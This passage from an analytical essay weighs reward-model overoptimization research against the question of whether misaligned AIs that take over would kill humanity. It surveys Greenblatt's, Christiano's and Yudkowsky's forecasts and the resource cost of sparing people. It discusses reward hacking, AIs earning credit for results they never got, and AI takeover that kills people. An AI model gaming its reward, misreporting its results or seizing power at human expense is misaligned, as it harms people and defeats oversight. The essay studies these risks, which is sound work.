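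They also found that the gold score peaked at almost the same KL for a language model with 6 billion parameters as for one with 1.2 billion, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. This is mildly good news for optimists, because it suggests that a more capable model doesn't automatically exploit a flawed reward sooner. But they compared only two sizes, and they expect that their formulas may fail for models that can deliberately manipulate the proxy, which neither of these could. The AIs that Redwood Research describes seem closer to having that ability, since their persuasive write-ups earn them credit for results they never got.

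Fresh feedback should help a great deal. If people train a new reward model k times along the way, the formula for reinforcement learning becomes

R = d(α − β·ln d + β·ln k)

which puts the peak k times as far out and makes it k times as high. This assumes that each new proxy is as good as the last and that the distances simply add up, and it can't hold for every k. It supports the hope that people could keep a gradually improving AI on course by correcting it often, as long as they survive its mistakes.

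### What later measurements changed

The basic pattern has held up. The 2026 survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* still describes overoptimization as a proxy score continuing to improve while actual quality stalls and eventually declines.

Overoptimization also occurs with newer methods that train a language model directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) measured how often GPT-4 preferred such a model's answers to ones written by humans. The formula Gao's team had found for reinforcement learning also fitted these results, with about half the typical error of a simpler curve. Correcting for the models' tendency to write long answers didn't solve the problem and may have made it worse, which suggests that removing one known flaw from a proxy can leave plenty of others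 to exploit.

The 2022 experiment left unclear how the peak depends on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) studied this in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, using a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion and up to 300,000 comparisons. They tested each proxy on 128 new prompts, with 8,192 answers to each. They optimized against the proxies in two ways, by best-of-n and by weighting the answers with the Boltzmann formula.

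The peak gold score grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, this curve explained 99.2 percent of the variation in the peaks, compared with 57 percent for a straight line, though a plain logarithm did almost as well. The pattern held when the team added noise that changed about a third of the labels.

This kind of growth is very slow. If the gain were exactly proportional to the square root of the logarithm, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by about 40 percent. Doubling the gain achieved with 600 comparisons would take 600⁴ comparisons, or about 130 billion.

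Aouad and colleagues also derive a rule for how hard to optimize a proxy. The KL that developers can use before they risk overoptimizing grows with the logarithm of the number of relevant comparisons, so ten times as much data justifies choosing among roughly ten times as many answers. The rule comes from a simplified model in which answer quality follows a bell curve, and the team has not yet tested it with human judges or reinforcement learning.

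Researchers can now predict the peak fairly well in the laboratory, where they have a gold model to check against. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that developers of general-purpose AI can't locate the breaking point in advance, and conclude that such systems need a firm limit on optimization. The successful prediction for 60,000 answers shows that the point can sometimes be located in advance. But to make that prediction, Gao's team needed the true scores of answers that the proxy had overrated, and nobody could safely collect the equivalent data about human extinction.

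### Why some errors are worse than others

In the simplest case, a proxy equals true quality plus random noise, and both follow bell curves. The share of each extra point of proxy score that represents real improvement is then

variance of true quality / (variance of true quality + variance of noise)

If the noise has three times the variance of true quality, each point gained on the proxy score adds only a quarter of a point of true quality on average. That gain is always positive, so Gao and colleagues point out that noise like this can't explain why their gold scores fell. They think the proxy failed mostly because it misjudged answers unlike those it was trained on. For example, if longer answers are always better in the training data, the proxy learns to reward length, and optimization then makes answers too long.

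The outcome also depends on how common large errors are, as El-Mhamdi and Hoang found. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) that when large errors are rare enough, loosening the penalty for straying from the original model lets true utility rise without limit. When large errors are more common (a heavy-tailed distribution), some models can earn an arbitrarily high reward and still be no more useful than the original.

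An invented example shows how a model could do this with little penalty. Suppose the original model gives a certain worthless answer once in a billion tries, and the proxy mistakenly scores it at a million. Raising the probability of that answer to 1 in 1,000 adds about 1,000 to the average reward. The resulting KL is only about 0.013, less than a tenth of the KL from writing two answers and keeping the better one. The other 999 answers in 1,000 are the same as before, so average usefulness hardly changes.

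"Catastrophic" here means that optimization achieves nothing, which for a chatbot is only disappointing. For human survival, the rare answer matters more than the average one. If the rare answer were an action that killed everyone, a 1 in 1,000 chance of it would be alarming even if the AI behaved normally the rest of the time.

Kwa and colleagues measured the tails of some real reward models and found them consistent with light-tailed error. They caution that heavy tails are common in the real world, so future sources of reward may have them. Maier and colleagues are more pessimistic. They think real harm is plausibly the default under strong optimization, because the conditions for a better result are narrow. The measurements are evidence against this view for the reward models tested, but they don't rule it out for an AI acting in the world.

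Light tails don't guarantee safety either, because the errors may depend on the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi study a goal and an error that both follow bell curves and may be correlated. As optimization continues, the goal changes by

(a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

for each extra point of proxy score, where a is the variance of the goal, b the variance of the error and c their covariance, which is negative if the proxy tends to overrate outcomes that are bad for people. They prove that if the goal varies more than the error, the goal keeps improving whatever the correlation. They call this "benign", even though the proxy becomes nearly useless for ranking the very best options.

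The formula can also give a negative result when the error varies more than the goal. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, it gives −0.25, so each extra point of proxy score makes the outcome a quarter of a point worse. This doesn't require a heavy tail, only large errors that tend to favor the wrong outcomes.

In the heavy-tailed example, the goal's value can't fall below 0 and averages 1 before optimization. The largest errors occur where the goal's value is lowest, so a search for a high proxy score finds outcomes where that value is close to 0. Surprisingly, it falls faster if the errors have a lighter tail. When the proxy score reaches 10 times the smallest possible error, the goal's value is roughly 0.01 in one version and 0.0001 in another with a lighter tail. We therefore can't predict what optimization will do to people just from how often large errors occur.

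### Is it a face at all?

These experiments measure how good a model's answers are, not whether humans survive, and survival is a much coarser standard. A rambling three-page answer is worse than a short one, but it is still an answer. A model could lose most of its gold score while producing passable text.

We can see how much a coarse standard might help by extending the invented example (α = 1, β = 0.2) far beyond anything the experiments measured. Suppose the quality of individual answers follows a bell curve around the average, with a standard deviation of 1 at every level of optimization. An answer is excellent if it scores above 2 and passable if it scores above −2.

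| KL | Average gold score | Excellent answers | Passable answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.3% | 97.7% |
| 6.25 | 1.25 | 23% | 99.9% |
| 25 | 0 | 2.3% | 97.7% |
| 36 | −1.2 | 0.07% | 79% |
| 58 | −4 | about 1 in a billion | 2.3% |

At a KL of 36, almost no answers are excellent, but about four in five are still passable. This fits the optimist's view that humanity could still survive when it no longer flourishes. By a KL of 58, nearly all answers fail even the coarse standard.

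To find out whether real systems behave like this, researchers would have to count how many answers pass each standard as optimization pressure rises, because averages and win rates can't show it. The counts might be quite different from those in the table if optimization made the answers more varied as well as worse.

The prediction about faces is less comforting. The people who made it expected the image the discriminator scored highest to look like something from DeepDream, which most of us wouldn't recognize as a face. Such an image would fail the coarse standard as well as the fine one.

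The gold model is an imperfect substitute for people. Gao and colleagues note that their experiment leaves out any difference between what the labels reward and what humans want. The gold model and the proxies may also make similar mistakes because they are similar kinds of model. If so, the true damage would be larger than the gold score indicates.

The experiments also leave out conflict over resources. A long-winded answer wastes a reader's time but doesn't use up their food or land. Tests on chatbot answers therefore can't show how strongly an AI's errors would bias it toward futures in which it controls those resources.

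## What keeping humans alive would cost, and whether slight care is enough

An AI that maximizes its score will kill people for even a tiny gain if it places no value on their lives. But if the gain is tiny, an AI that valued their lives only slightly would score higher by leaving them alone, however strongly it optimized. This may be the best reason to expect survival, because it holds even if the AI is extremely powerful, has mostly wrong values and gets whatever it wants. The optimist still has to show that the AI would give up little by keeping people alive and that it would care about them at all.

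### Mostly a matter of delay

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Nate Soares argues that an AI completely indifferent to people would kill them. Living things contain energy it could use, the Earth would freeze if it enclosed the Sun to collect its light, and people might build a rival superintelligence.

Paul Christiano, who helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, replied in the comments that the argument needs numbers. He guesses that an AI would gain between one trillionth and one billionth of its resources by killing everyone. Most of that gain comes from speed. An AI that built industry as fast as possible would wreck the climate and kill a lot of people as a side effect. Christiano guesses that keeping the Earth livable would delay the AI by closer to a month than a year.

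Delay reduces the resources within reach, because the universe is expanding and some galaxies move permanently out of reach every year. In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) estimates the loss at about one part in five billion a year. At that rate, Christiano's billionth corresponds to a delay of five years and his trillionth to a delay of about two days.

Ryan Greenblatt reaches similar figures in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, which he describes as low-effort notes on a very speculative topic. He separately estimates what an AI would give up to preserve each of three things.

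| What the AI preserves | Greenblatt's estimate of the cost | Delay with the same cost, at Ord's rate |
|---|---|---|
| The Earth's environment | Probably less than one billionth | Less than 5 years |
| People's bodies, perhaps in shelters | Less than for the environment; probably under a month's delay, very likely under a year | Under a month to a year |
| Uploads of people's minds | Perhaps one trillionth, or even less | About 2 days |

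In a later discussion, Greenblatt described how an AI might keep the delay so short. It could expand at full speed until it had enough industry to build shelters, pause when necessary to move people into them, and then resume expanding. This would save people but not oceans or forests. Sparing those too would require more building in space, which he thinks would probably add less than a year to the delay.

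An AI would lose much less by leaving humans sunlight and land than by delaying its expansion into space. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky calculates that the Earth intercepts only about 4.5 parts in 10 billion of the Sun's light. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts, or roughly 1/200,000 of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Growing food takes far more, but even the entire Sun would be a tiny part of what an AI could reach. The 20 billion or so galaxies within reach, the subject of *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord, 2021), contain at least 10^21 stars. An AI would lose about 17 billion of those stars by waiting a month, and only one by giving humanity the Sun.

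In the Boltzmann model, a gap this small means that far more optimization pressure is needed to make death likely. When a million survival outcomes each scored 0.1 below a single lethal one, the chance of death reached 50 percent at a pressure of about 138. With a gap of one part in 60 billion, it reaches 50 percent at about 830 billion. If the AI valued human survival at more than one part in 60 billion of its total score, the survival outcomes would score higher than the lethal one.

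### Greenblatt's forecast

Greenblatt uses these costs to forecast what happens if misaligned AIs take over. He defines a takeover as AIs seizing effectively all power, rather than acquiring it through deals they mostly keep. His figures are all personal judgments.

He begins with industrial expansion. He thinks it is about 85 percent likely that the AIs have at least a small motivation to keep people alive, and about 20 percent likely that a small motivation would not be enough. The chance that it exists and suffices is therefore

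0.85 × 0.80 = 68%

or roughly 70 percent. He gives three main reasons why it might not suffice.

If an AI is impatient and values everything 1 percent less for each year it has to wait, it would lose about 0.08 percent of what it wants from a month's delay, some 50 million times as much as a patient AI would lose. Greenblatt points out that impatient AIs would also have less reason to take over and more reason to accept deals from people.

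Rival AIs might be racing each other. For example, two equally large AIs might both double their industry every month and eventually divide everything in proportion to size. If one of them stops for a month to protect people, its share falls from a half to a third. The pause barely reduces the total to be divided, but the AI that pauses loses a sixth of it. Christiano considers this kind of conflict the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover.

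An AI that cares slightly about human survival might also never act on that care. People and organizations are bad at acting on extremely small priorities, even ones that require few resources, and an AI could be too.

Greenblatt then allows for perhaps a 30 percent chance that the AIs care enough about people to spend more than a thousandth of their resources on them. This lowers the chance that their motivation falls short from 20 percent to about 15 percent. He also allows that they might not want to expand quickly. He ends up with a 25 percent chance that industrial expansion kills a large fraction of humanity, including a 15 percent chance that it kills everyone.

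The AIs might also want to kill people, or to alter them so much that it amounts to killing them, perhaps because humans were so prominent in their training. Greenblatt gives this an 8 percent chance of killing many people and a 4 percent chance of killing everyone. The takeover could also be deadly, since a fairly weak AI might find it easier to win by killing its opponents. If expansion doesn't cause extinction, he expects the takeover to kill about 25 percent of people on average, with a 5 percent chance of killing everyone.

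If these three causes of extinction are independent, the chance that at least one of them occurs is

1 − 0.85 × 0.96 × 0.95 ≈ 22%

which he rounds to about 25 percent. In the other 75 percent of cases, he expects about 35 percent of people to die, which adds another 26 percent or so. The total is about 50 percent expected deaths, given a takeover. He counts people as dead if an AI rewires them without consent or uploads them in a way they would reject on reflection, but not if they agreed to the upload.

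If keeping humans alive takes few resources, that reduces deaths from an AI's expansion much more than it reduces deaths from its takeover. An AI that would give up a billionth of its resources to keep humans alive might still kill half of humanity if doing so raised its chance of winning from 90 to 95 percent.

### Other people's guesses

In earlier comments on Soares's post, Greenblatt put the chance that the AIs kill more than 99 percent of people at 50 percent, with a two-thirds chance in those cases that they kill everyone. He later lowered the 50 percent estimate to 20 percent. Since publishing the forecast, he has become a bit less optimistic about industrial expansion but has kept his estimate of the chance of extinction at about 25 percent.

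| Who | Judgment | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| A participant in a related debate | About 5% chance that misaligned AI directly causes extinction | Transformative AI arrives this century |
| Greenblatt | About 25% chance of extinction, 50% expected deaths | Misaligned AIs take over |
| Christiano | About 50% chance of billions of deaths | AIs take over |
| A commenter on Greenblatt's forecast | About 89% expected deaths | AIs take over |

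The lowest figure isn't directly comparable with the others, because it also covers the worlds where no takeover happens.

The commenter with the highest figure expects a takeover to kill either very few people or nearly everyone. The commenter argues that most airliner accidents kill nobody and about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, because only a narrow range of speeds and angles would kill about half the passengers. Similarly, an AI would need a very particular mix of power and concern to kill four billion people and then stop. People who saw the oceans about to boil would also fight back, which would give the AI a new reason to kill them. This argument counts against any forecast in which billions die incidentally while the rest live on undisturbed, but it doesn't show which extreme is more likely.

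A commenter on Greenblatt's post accepted most of his reasoning and disagreed only about the chance that AIs would care even slightly, putting it at no more than 10 to 15 percent, where Greenblatt says 85. Changing only that number to 15 percent in his first calculation lowers the chance that slight care exists and suffices from 68 percent to 12. Most of the disagreement about deaths from expansion is therefore about where the care would come from.

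### Why would an AI care at all?

Christiano argues that a little care is common among the minds we know. People collectively spend far more than a trillionth of humanity's resources, or about $100 a year, on protecting the environment, treating fictional characters well, and respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. He thinks preferences form in messy ways, so an AI could easily come to care slightly about the civilization that built it. It will have learned from the writing of people who are often kind, and its training will have rewarded it for treating people well.

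Yudkowsky replies that the small size of the sacrifice gives little reason to expect an AI to make it. Sparing the Earth's sunlight would take the same share of an AI's resources as $77 is of $170 billion, his figure for the businessman Bernard Arnault's fortune. Arnault won't send you $77 merely because he can afford it. If he gave $77 to every possible cause, he would run out of money after about 2.2 billion of them, and there are many more possible causes than that. Likewise, the chess program Stockfish plays to keep its pawns even in games it could easily win without them.

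This is a good answer to people who think an indifferent AI would leave us alone because space is big. It is weaker against Christiano, who doesn't treat humanity as a random pick from billions of causes. Humans built the AI, wrote most of what it learned from and gave it its early tasks, so it is much more likely to care about them than about a random cause. Yudkowsky agrees that an AI could spare us if it wanted to, but says our survival depends almost entirely on whether it wants to.

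AIs might also spare people in exchange for something they want. Greenblatt at one point attributed about 60 percent of his confidence in slight care to trade and 40 percent to the AI's own preferences. An AI could trade with aliens it meets later. It could also engage in *acausal trade* with distant beings it never meets, where parties who can't communicate each do what the other would want because they expect the other to do the same. For example, humans who kept control of their AI in some other part of reality might simulate AIs that wrongly believe they have taken over, and reward the ones that treat their creators well.

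*Why ASI might preserve its progenitors* adds that an AI unsure about other civilizations might keep people alive as a hedge, because killing them is irreversible and those civilizations might punish it. But the essay also notes that an AI could regard people as a threat, and that distant observers would have trouble checking how it treated them, so it might kill everyone and fake the evidence. The incentive to keep people alive is weakest for an AI that considers only what its actions directly cause.

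After further reflection, Greenblatt put the chance that AIs would care enough for their own reasons at about 35 percent, and the chance that trade would give them enough incentive at about 75 percent. If these were independent, the chance of at least one would be 84 percent, close to his original 85 percent. But he agrees that they are correlated, and his 75 percent is conditional on the AIs taking such trades seriously and on nobody else being able to offer more for a different outcome. The correlation and the conditions both lower the combined figure.

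Trade might not keep anyone's body alive either. An AI could scan people's brains, store the scans and sell them a billion years later. Soares finds this plausible but thinks most people would call it death. Greenblatt replies that some buyers would want people treated as those people wish, and that scanning everyone would also cause a delay, so an AI would save little by choosing scans over bodies.

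An AI might also keep people alive because it profits from what they make. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) models a misaligned, acquisitive AI that can either trade with people or rob them. If it takes everything, people flee and its future income falls, so it takes only part of what they make. People can also threaten to produce no more than they need to live, which can lead a patient AI to pay in advance for goods it would otherwise have stolen. This protection doesn't depend on the AI caring about anyone, but people must make something it wants, so the protection could end once the AI had built better workers.

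### Peaches and apples

In the discussion of Greenblatt's forecast, one commenter objected that an AI that cares slightly about people needn't give them even a slight share of resources. In the commenter's example, someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at $0.05 buys only peaches when the two cost the same, rather than buying apples 1 percent of the time.

In the same way, an AI might prefer a world with people to an otherwise identical world without them and still kill everyone, because its actual choice is between people and whatever it could make from the galaxies it would lose by sparing them. Even if saving the Earth meant giving up only one galaxy, that galaxy would contain about a hundred billion stars. A billionth of the reachable universe would be about 20 galaxies.

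The AI would also have to keep choosing us. According to the commenter, a weak preference that shows up when you ask an AI a single quick question may vanish over a long plan, because each step gives the AI another chance to switch to what it cares about more. Suppose it chooses to spare the Earth 90 percent of the time, and a plan gives it 50 separate chances to reconsider. The chance that it spares the Earth every time is

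0.9^50 ≈ 0.5%

This assumes that each decision is independent and that a single change of mind cannot be undone. An AI that made one binding decision, or moved people to safety early, would avoid much of the problem.

Greenblatt answered that by slight care he means the AI will actually give up a billionth or a trillionth of its resources, even after learning how vast they are, which is stronger than a slight preference. He doesn't assume that the AI gets tired of galaxies or likes variety. He points out that even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to get one more galaxy.

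The commenter replied that this describes humans reasonably well but fits AIs trained by reinforcement learning poorly. Another critic thought it would be very strange for a superintelligence to ignore how much it was giving up, since the same habit would damage its abilities elsewhere. The AI might also set aside small shares for things it likes, but like so many things that humans get no share.

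### A fixed amount or a fixed share

We can write the disagreement as an inequality. Let R be the resources the AI could eventually control, δ the share it loses by sparing people, u(R) the value it gets from resources, and c the value it places on people being alive. It spares them if

c > u(R) − u((1 − δ)R)

If each extra star is worth as much to the AI as the last, then u(R) = R and the condition becomes c > δR. If c is fixed, people become less safe as R grows. With δ at one part in 60 billion and R at 10^21 stars, the AI has to value humanity at more than about 17 billion stars, or about two stars per person, to meet the condition.

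An AI that cares only slightly about people might not accept that. The reader who doubted Greenblatt's 85 percent illustrated slight care with an AI that loses 1 point for each person killed and gains 1,000 points for each star it uses. The reader thought this AI would slow its expansion to avoid killing people. But killing all eight billion people would lose it 8 billion points, the same as losing 8 million stars. At Ord's rate, the reachable universe loses that many stars in about 21 minutes, so this AI would wait that long to save everyone, but not a month.

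The result changes if c grows with R. An AI that is willing to spend a share s of its resources on keeping people alive spares them if s > δ, however rich it becomes. Sharply diminishing returns would have the same effect. If u(R) = ln R, the right-hand side is approximately δ for every R, so even a fixed c of one ten-billionth is about six times the value needed to outweigh a month's delay.

Yudkowsky expects at least one of an AI's many preferences to have no limit. If the AI adds its preferences together, the unlimited one eventually outweighs any fixed amount of care for humans.

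An AI might also follow a rule against killing instead of weighing human survival against its other goals. A commenter on Soares's post thinks AIs trained on human culture could easily learn to respect the boundaries of beings that already exist. Such an AI wouldn't go out of its way to create humans, but it would avoid harming the ones it found, no matter how many stars it could gain by killing them. The AI would still have to keep the rule as it became more powerful and redesigned itself.

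### Caring about something slightly different

Soares thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something resembling humans. His main worry is that the AI wouldn't preserve us, because he expects weak preferences about humans to become distorted, and the people now alive probably wouldn't be the best way to satisfy them. Humans who set out to preserve nature might still remove the suffering of wild animals, and an AI might likewise change humanity while "preserving" it. He would count replacing us with an improved copy as killing us.

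Yudkowsky and Soares develop this in the online supplement to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies. They imagine an AI that picks up millions or billions of preferences, one of which is for "free people getting what they want", and spends a millionth or a billionth of the universe on it. They doubt that even this would turn out well, because the AI's other preferences would interfere and because the phrase can mean so many things. Among their examples:

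- The AI grants every wish without safeguards, and humanity dies the first time someone wishes for its destruction.
- It satisfies people's desires for cruelty and revenge along with their desires for love and joy.
- It holds humanity to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years.
- It lets people change, but steers them toward what it would like them to become.
- It counts nearly all living things as people and builds a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals.

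They offer these as illustrations and expect reality to be stranger. They conclude that caring about people in the right way is itself a narrow target.

These examples give much more reason to doubt that humans would flourish than that they would survive. Everyone clearly dies only in the example of the unguarded wishes, and the nematode paradise may or may not include humans. In the other three, people are alive, though they may be cruel, stuck or slowly changing to fit someone else's idea of a human. Anyone who considers self-government essential would reject all five futures, but the list is mildly reassuring if survival is the only requirement.

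Christiano thinks the target is wider than Soares suggests. He argues that if you try to help some creatures and they tell you they hate your plan, you would naturally try another, and that you don't need a complete theory of their welfare to avoid murdering them. Soares answered that people might agree to each step of a process and end up somewhere they would have rejected at the start. But the exchange moved him somewhat toward expecting that a misaligned AI would keep people and warp them instead of killing them.

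Small preferences could also be malicious. Another participant asked why an AI that can have a trillionth part of kindness couldn't also have a trillionth part of pleasure in its enemies' suffering. Christiano thinks spite is less likely, because it would rarely have helped the AI during training. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* gives a related reason for hope. Factory-farmed animals suffer because farmers get something from them, but a mature superintelligence would need nothing from people, so it would have no practical reason to make their lives worse. On this view, people survive but never regain control of the future.

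### What each side has to assume

The table shows what a patient AI with no rivals would do if it could reach 10^21 stars and sparing people would delay it by a month.

| The AI's motives | What happens to people |
|---|---|
| It places no value on people | They die |
| It values each person at a thousandth of a star, and every star equally | They die |
| It values each person at three stars, and every star equally | They live |
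| It will spend a ten-billionth of whatever it has on keeping them alive | They live |
| It has a firm rule against killing anyone who already exists | They live |
| It will spend a ten-billionth on the most pleasing humans it can design | Designed humans replace them |

Pessimists are right about survival if an AI judges futures only by the final arrangement of matter, values each additional galaxy as much as the last, and places a fixed, modest value on people or none at all. They are also right if it cares about a type of being rather than the particular people who exist. Optimists are right if the AI reserves a share of its resources for the people already here or follows a rule that protects them, provided that it is patient and no rival forces it to hurry.

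Training could plausibly produce either kind of motive. Developers reward AIs for finishing tasks, which favors motives that more resources would always help satisfy. They also train AIs to refuse certain actions whatever the reward, which is closer to instilling a rule. Neither kind of training has yet been tested in a situation where an AI could gain a galaxy's worth of resources.
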